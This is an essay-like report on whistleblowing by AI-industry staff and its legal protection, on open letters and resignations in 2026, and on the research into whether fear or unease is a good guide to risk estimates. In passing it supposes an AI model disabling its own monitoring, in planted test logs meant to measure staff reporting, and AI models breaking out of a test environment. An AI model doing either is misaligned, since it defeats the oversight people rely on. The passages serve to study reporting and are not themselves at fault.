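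Internal reporting channels also had problems. When the campaign *Call on AI Companies* began, five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a complaint led to a dispute. Most OpenAI staff could lose their jobs at short notice, along with large future payouts.

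Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has punished someone for speaking up. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whichever account is right, colleagues who saw only the order of events may have concluded that objecting was dangerous.

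### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, gives some AI workers specific protection. It forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, or to make them sign contracts that prevent such reports. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains the main conditions:

- Any employee can report a violation of the law, including a false public statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents, can report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.
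- The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also involve certain weapons, serious crimes or cyberattacks by an AI acting without meaningful human oversight, or a loss of control.
- Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and tell their board about the reports every quarter.

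The law lowers R most for people who are sure it covers them. Suppose a tester would lose 1 by speaking up with legal protection and 4 without it, and she thinks there is a 50% chance she counts as a covered employee. Her expected loss is 2.5, which puts her threshold at 32%, compared with 18% for someone who is certain of protection. She also has to judge whether the danger is large enough to qualify, and LawAI worries that this will discourage people from reporting, since the harm from a new kind of AI failure is hard to calculate.

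California's AI law doesn't protect contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though an employee can also sue for damages. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified for protection. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects reports of catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention the press or the public, so it offers little protection to someone who wants to sign an open letter.

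New York's general whistleblower law is broader in some ways, since it covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger to the public even if no one has broken a law. In September 2026 the state's attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

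As of August 2026, the United States had no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI workers, though Sayidali and colleagues described several proposals before Congress. The strongest would protect anyone at an AI company who reported a "substantial and specific" danger, and would not require California's threshold of 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues campaign for stronger protection, but LawAI's separate analysis supports their main criticisms of the California law.

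### From 13 signatures to 1,171

In July 2026, two years after the "Right to Warn" letter, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress.

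That is 90 times as many signatures as in 2024, but fear had not necessarily grown as much, because signing was much safer in 2026. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. An employee whose boss has already signed risks little by signing too, and might find it awkward to refuse. The request was also only for the ability to slow down, which is milder than a demand to stop, so a false alarm would have done less harm.

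We can estimate the effect of a fall in R alone by imagining a group whose estimates have the same median as those in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 5%, and are spread like the upper half of that survey's estimates. If everyone in the group decided by the threshold, about 11% would speak when R was 4 and about 27% when R was 1, so the number of warnings would more than double without anyone becoming more worried.

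The same calculation shows why early warners are a poor guide to their colleagues' views. When R is 4, everyone who speaks thinks the danger is at least 45% likely, even though the typical researcher puts it at 5%. As speaking gets easier, people with lower estimates join in. Real researchers also differ in their wealth, their enjoyment of attention and their concern for the public, so we can't infer from a signature how likely the signer thinks the danger is.

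John Schulman of Thinking Machines gave a reason for signing that fits Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms. He wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies and governments might need to coordinate. It had more than a thousand names on it, so an employee no longer had to wonder whether colleagues shared the worry.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon's resignation in September looks more like the costly warnings of 2024. He told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain by raising the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Giving up money to leave is evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right. It also makes it harder to believe that he was trying to make the company's products seem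 powerful, which is how sceptics sometimes dismiss warnings from AI companies.

He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but expected that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners. A regulator has much less to investigate in a forecast like this than in a concealed accident, so laws that protect reports of specific dangers may do little for people with his kind of concern.

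His account of his feelings also doesn't fit the simple explanation that fear of AI makes people speak. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) summarises his answers to questions online, in which he said he resigned partly because he felt hopeless about the future. Hopelessness might keep people quiet because they doubt that a warning will help, but it can also make a job seem less worth protecting, which lowers R.

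Dozens of people in the industry soon supported Coxon in public, according to Slashdot's summary of a CNN report. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. This is the pattern Grace described, in which one person accepts the embarrassment of going first and makes it easier for the next. However, some of them may have been about to speak anyway. Hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was wondering for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

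Staff also had a practical reason to speak when they did. Some told CNN that they expected to lose bargaining power as AI took over more of their work. A warning from an employee the company needs is more likely to change something, so B would be higher in 2026 than in later years. A burst of warnings could come from this calculation as well as from a sudden rise in fear.

Speaking out still drew public criticism. The News International reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly dismissed the warnings outright. Researchers who saw this may reasonably expect the same treatment if they speak out.

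### Counting what nobody reports

We can't tell from public warnings alone how many hazards went unreported. If six people come forward, there could have been 12 people with something to report, half of whom spoke up, or 120, of whom only one in 20 did.

The nonprofit AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, examined six publicly known cases. In all six, the person tried internal channels before going outside, and the company changed something afterwards. This fits the prediction that people start with the easier kind of report. The cases don't show that speaking up always works, because publicly known cases would leave out people whose concerns the company resolved internally and people who gave up after their manager ignored them.

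Coxon described fear that didn't lead to public warnings. He said that executives and senior researchers chose measured words for the press but expressed fear in private. He also told the BBC that some colleagues were considering buying rural property in case society became unstable. If he is right, some people think the danger is likely enough to consider changing their own plans but have not warned the public. This is one person's testimony about others, and his colleagues may have had other reasons for considering rural property.

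There is little survey evidence on whether AI staff would report a hazard. The study that Mousicos described found that AI workers kept safety concerns out of meetings to protect their reputations, and the advocacy brief *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says that anonymous surveys indicate a fear of retaliation. AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University for staff at six leading companies. The survey covers what concerns they could raise, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

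Even an anonymous survey will suffer from self-selection. People with a grievance may be more willing to answer, while those most afraid of retaliation may not trust that it is anonymous. A survey may also detect fear of consequences better than the effect of calm colleagues. Employees usually know if they are afraid of losing their equity, but the students in the smoke-filled room denied that the people around them had made any difference, and would presumably have said the same in a questionnaire.

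A company could get round this by planting known faults in some test results, such as a log in which a model disables its own monitoring, and counting how many of the people who saw them told anyone. Knowing how many faults it had planted, the company could calculate the share that went unreported, which it cannot learn by counting letters or resignations. It could also compare people who saw the log alone with people who saw it alongside unworried colleagues. The staff would need to know that such tests happened occasionally, and some might then report more than they otherwise would, or dismiss a real fault as another test.

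## When a feeling is information, and what corrects it when it is not

A tester who reads an AI model's log may feel uneasy before she can say what is wrong with it. If she dismisses the feeling as a bias, she may ignore something she has learned. Under Bayes' rule, a feeling is evidence of a hazard if people have it more often when the hazard is real than when it isn't. Suppose she feels uneasy about 60% of the logs that turn out to contain a serious fault and 20% of the harmless ones. Her unease then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which should raise her estimate of the chance of a serious fault from 5% to about 14%. If she has slept badly and feels uneasy about both kinds of log equally often, the ratio is 1 and the feeling should not change her estimate.

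Even a reliable feeling can mislead a researcher if she counts the same evidence twice. If one suspicious line made her uneasy, and she has already allowed for that line, her unease is not a reason to raise her risk estimate again.

Some philosophers and psychologists go further and claim that people can't judge risks well without emotion. Much of their evidence comes from patients who had lost their emotions.

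### Damasio's patients and the card game

The neurologist Antonio Damasio studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain. As the philosopher Sabine Roeser describes in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), they scored as well on intelligence tests as they had before the damage, and still knew that people shouldn't lie or steal. But they no longer felt emotions, became rude and inconsiderate, and didn't know how to behave in real situations.

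Damasio proposed that when a situation resembles one that went badly before, people's bodies react, for example by sweating, and that these reactions steer them away from repeating the mistake. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the research, presents this "somatic marker hypothesis" as a scientific account of gut feelings. Damasio's group tested it with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players turn over cards from four decks. According to *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, two of the decks have large wins but lose $250 on average over ten cards, while the other two have smaller wins but gain $250. One of the losing decks wins nine times out of ten, so players have to learn to avoid it from its rare, large losses.

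In 1997 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and others reported that healthy players began to sweat more before choosing from the bad decks between the 10th and 50th card. On average, these players couldn't express even a hunch about the decks until about the 50th card. The brain-damaged patients showed no such increase in sweating and kept preferring the bad decks. Bechara's team concluded that an unconscious feeling had guided the healthy players before they knew anything. But Fernie and Tunney (2013) point out in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* that the difference in sweating was never statistically significant.

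The players may also have known more than they said. Bechara's team had asked only general questions, such as what was going on in the game. In 2004, Maia and McClelland asked detailed questions about each deck and found that players knew enough to choose well much earlier than the general questions had suggested. They didn't measure sweating, so Fernie and Tunney repeated their study with 32 people and measured both knowledge and sweating. Most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and before then they didn't sweat more when about to choose a bad deck. Only the players who showed an understanding of the game reacted more strongly after losing on a bad deck. Reacting to losses may therefore help people learn, but this experiment gives no evidence that players sensed which decks were bad before they knew.

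In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and doing well at the game. Sweating could account for about 5% of the variation in performance, and researchers reported following the standard procedures in few of the studies they reviewed. Strong feelings can also interfere with learning. In *Performance Under Stress*, stressed players failed to learn enough about the decks to guide their choices, while unstressed players had learned enough after the first block of cards.

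Damasio's patients are good evidence that people with this kind of brain damage make bad decisions, and probably that emotion helps people act on what they know. The card game is much weaker evidence that feelings reveal probabilities before people can explain them. Even if feelings do this in the game, the players have already lost money on the same decks several times, and nobody has repeated experience of human extinction.

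### What numbers leave out

Paul Slovic came to defend feelings partly because lay people seemed to mean something broader than deaths when they rated "risk". Roeser recounts that lay people's estimates of yearly deaths were close to the experts'. Slovic and his colleagues later argued that emotions show people what they value.

In Slovic's view, analysis can also be too cold, because people who feel nothing about a number may not treat what it stands for as important. Someone might feel much the same about a disaster that kills 8 million people and one that kills 8 billion, and so put no more effort into preventing the second. The nuclear strategists whom Carol Cohn met could calculate, without thinking about the dead, how many missiles would survive a war. Slovic thinks feelings and analysis should correct each other.

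Roeser argues that people need moral emotions such as sympathy and indignation to notice whether a risk is fair and whether those exposed to it have agreed. Suppose two factories would each cause one death a year, one among well-paid workers who understand the risk and the other in a village that nobody consulted. The factories are equal in an analysis that counts only deaths, but someone who feels indignant on behalf of the villagers will see a difference.

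However, an analyst could notice the difference without feeling indignant. Slovic's list of 18 considerations behind lay people's judgements includes fairness and whether people face the risk voluntarily, and a calm person can work through such a list. Roeser could reply that Damasio's patients also knew moral rules but couldn't apply them. But this shows only that people may need some capacity for emotion, not that they need to feel indignant each time they assess a risk.

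Roeser, in *Ethical intuitions about risks*, accepts that intuitions are a bad guide to the size of a risk but defends them as a guide to whether the risk is morally acceptable. She is more cautious about fear than about sympathy, because fear can persist when the facts don't justify it, as fear of flying can. Sunstein (2010), in *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, doubts that moral feelings are so reliable. He argues that people's quick moral rules usually work well but go wrong outside the situations they suit.

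### Emotions as expressions of value

The legal scholar Dan Kahan defends emotion in a different way in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008). He argues that when people react emotionally to nuclear power or guns, they are often working out which position fits their values. For example, people who value equality highly tend to worry about industrial pollution, and people who value individual freedom highly tend to worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. In one survey he cites, 87% of opponents of further gun control said that banning law-abiding people from owning guns for self-protection would be wrong even if gun control greatly reduced crime, so better crime statistics would be unlikely to change their minds.

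Kahan, Slovic and others tested this idea on nanotechnology, which about 80% of their participants knew little or nothing about. If people use feelings as a substitute for knowledge, feelings should matter less as people learn more. If they instead use feelings to express their values, feelings should matter more, because people need to know something about a technology to tell whether it fits their values. The second prediction was correct. Feelings were more strongly related to judgements of risk among people who already knew something about nanotechnology, and among those who read about it before answering.

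Kahan says that the study is not conclusive, and the affect heuristic could also explain the result. People who have read about a technology have more images of it, and so may have stronger feelings to consult. But if his theory is right, it gives us reason to be cautious about estimates of probability. A reactor is no more likely to melt down because the person assessing it cares about equality, so if that concern raises their estimate, the estimate is biased under this report's criterion. The problem may affect specialists too, since Kahan and Slovic (2006) say in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that worldviews also pervade expert assessments.

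A feeling can also express a value that deserves no respect. Kahan gives the example of patients who accept the larger risks of surgery but are terrified that their surgeon might have HIV. Their fear may come from a wish to condemn people they associate with AIDS. He therefore thinks we should judge emotions by whether the values behind them are right.

These arguments support using emotion to judge how bad or unfair a risk is, but not how probable it is. Someone may be angry that AI companies are exposing the whole world to a danger without asking anyone. That anger responds to a real lack of consent, and it would be as reasonable if the chance of catastrophe were 1% as if it were 10%. It therefore can't help anyone decide between those numbers.

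### When an expert's unease deserves trust

Experts sometimes know things they can't explain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in newborn intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests were positive. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

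According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop intuitions like this only when there are reliable signs of what is going to happen and they have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A baby who is becoming ill shows early signs, and the nurse soon finds out whether she was right. By contrast, Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such events are practically unpredictable, so no amount of experience would help.

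Feedback can also be misleading. They mention an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues to check, without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. An AI tester could make a milder version of this mistake by investigating only the logs that worry her. She would find faults in some of those and none in the rest, which she hadn't checked.

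A tester whose team later examines every log could meet both conditions, and her unease about a similar log would deserve attention. It would deserve less if the next model failed in a new way. Her unease about whether humanity will survive until 2100 meets neither condition. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill in one person "fractionated expertise", and think it is normal. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail.

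An expert may also feel uneasy because a case doesn't resemble anything they have seen. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to notice this a sign of real expertise. The feeling is a good reason to investigate, but the expert can't infer from it how likely a disaster is.

Experts cannot tell whether an intuition is sound from how sure they feel. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he knew each one and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

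### If you expect to be frightened later

Feelings about AI may become stronger as the technology becomes easier to picture. Joe Carlsmith, who has worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, noticed this in himself when he tried a new language model. He had expected such models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023), he argues that people who expect to become more worried should often raise their estimates of the risk now.

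The argument depends on a rule of probability. A coherent person's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Carlsmith's example concerns GPT-6, which was then a distant prospect. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their estimate today should be:

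0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

But someone who can't yet picture such a model may imagine being only slightly worried by it. If they think a frightening model is 80% likely, and expect to put the risk at 20% after seeing one and 10% otherwise, their estimate today will be 18%. Then the model arrives, it frightens them much more than they had imagined, and they say 50%. Most of that rise was avoidable, because they already thought the model would probably be frightening.

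People can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move without breaking this rule. The person at 42% has an 80% chance of going up to 50%, but a 20% chance of falling to 10% balances this. The rule does limit how likely a large rise can be. The chance that an estimate will ever become x times as large can't be more than 1 in x, or the average of the later estimates would be higher than the present one.

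The calm researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% must therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching the frightened researcher's 10%. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she will see something that takes her to 10%, her estimate should already be at least 3%. Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own work. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI were built. He realised he would be far more worried than that if he were looking at machines that could outthink people, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

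Even a frightening event should raise someone's estimate of a risk only slightly if they expected it. If they had thought the event 90% likely, it can multiply their estimate by at most 1/0.9, which would take 10% to about 11%. Suppose a researcher had been 90% sure that AI models would break out of a test environment, and her estimate of the risk rose from 10% to 30% when it happened. Either she hadn't really expected it, or she had learned something else, or she was reacting to how vivid it was. The rule also applies to hope, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

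Carlsmith says his estimate varies from day to day. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the story of an AI takeover seems too specific to believe. One of his readers calculated that a coherent person whose estimate is 20% should think there is less than a 0.5% chance that it will rise to 30% and fall back to 20% ten times in a row. People who expect their p(doom) to keep rising and falling with their mood should probably report something like an average.

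A small, predictable rise in your estimate of a risk can be reasonable. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream that says so. You will probably pass that point without seeing a sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe could similarly become a little more worried as it gets closer. They couldn't reasonably go from 8% to 50% without some new and surprising evidence.

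These rules can't settle whether later fear will be wise. Someone with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash more likely once on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgement. People who trust the fear they expect to feel should raise their estimate today, and those who don't should refuse to raise it when the fear comes.

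Carlsmith also warns against keeping a bad estimate just to stay consistent. Someone who once put the risk at 0.01% and now finds the danger plausible may have been wrong before, and should say so.

### Which corrections have evidence behind them

Researchers can try several methods to correct for their feelings. Some of these have improved experts' judgements in other fields, but none of the tests measured whether the methods removed the effect of fear or calm.

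| Correction | Evidence from experts |
|---|---|
| State probability and value separately | Little; most evidence comes from lay people |
| Use anonymous, structured questions | Tested in several fields, but not as a cure for emotion |
| Use a formula instead of a judgement | Strong, where there are many similar past cases |
| Score short-term forecasts | Good for measuring accuracy; unclear for long-range estimates |
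| Ask what would change your mind | Tried on AI risk, with little effect |
| Imagine that the plan has failed | Mainly advice |
| Pair people with opposite views | A few cases with no comparison group |

Asking separately how likely an outcome is and how good or bad it would be takes little effort and makes disagreements clearer. Lay people can evidently answer the two questions differently, and the Swiss students' dread was more closely related to their answers about value than to their answers about frequency. But feelings can still affect the probability someone states, so separating the questions mostly keeps people from mistaking a difference in values for a difference in forecasts.

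Anonymity protects people from ridicule, and structured methods make them answer the same precise questions. The recent Delphi survey of AI experts used both, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they improved the answers. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a more testable method, in which experts also answer questions from their field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts who do well on these questions get more weight in the combined answer. In dozens of expert panels, the weighted answers have usually scored better than a simple average, though critics doubt how well this advantage carries over to new questions.

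The best-tested correction is to replace much of the judgement with a simple formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgements with those of formulas, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no clear difference in the other 65. Formulas do better partly because they give the same answer to the same case every time. In one study, a formula built from a clinician's own past judgements was almost always more accurate on new cases than the clinician.

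Nobody can build a reliable formula for predicting the risk of extinction, because there are no past cases to fit it to. Researchers could get some of a formula's consistency by writing down their estimates on several different days and averaging them. This should reduce the effect of a bad week, but not of ten years of dread, which would affect every estimate.

Scoring people's forecasts gives them the feedback they need to develop reliable intuition. In tournaments on world politics in the early 2010s, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and others found that volunteers forecast more accurately after brief training in probability and when they worked in teams. However, Kahneman and Klein warn that good feedback on short-term questions can make professionals overconfident about long-term ones. If an AI researcher has an excellent record of predicting next year's benchmark results, other people, and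 especially the researcher, could place too much trust in that researcher's forecasts about extinction.

Experiments on students give some support to the practice of asking what would change one's mind. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with strong views on the death penalty read studies about it. Those who asked themselves whether they would have accepted a study if its results had been the opposite judged the evidence less one-sidedly. Telling people to be fair and unbiased didn't help. The specialists and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project looked for questions whose answers would change their minds about AI, but found few that would change their minds much.

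In Gary Klein's "premortem", a related exercise for teams, everyone imagines that the plan has been a disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. People seem to think of more criticisms when they are told that a failure is certain, but Kahneman and Klein don't report a test of whether the exercise makes experts' estimates more accurate. A frightened group might benefit more from imagining that it is 2100, no catastrophe has happened, and they have to explain why their warnings were wrong.

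Pairing people with opposite views worked unusually well for Kahneman and Klein. Kahneman had spent his career studying experts' mistakes, and Klein had studied their successes. They expected to disagree, but over several years they found that they agreed on most of the important questions. Their sharpest differences were emotional. Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident experts proved wrong, and Klein still disliked the word "bias". The records of nurses, firefighters and stock pickers helped them agree on the facts, whereas the two sides in the AI project were arguing about something that has never happened.
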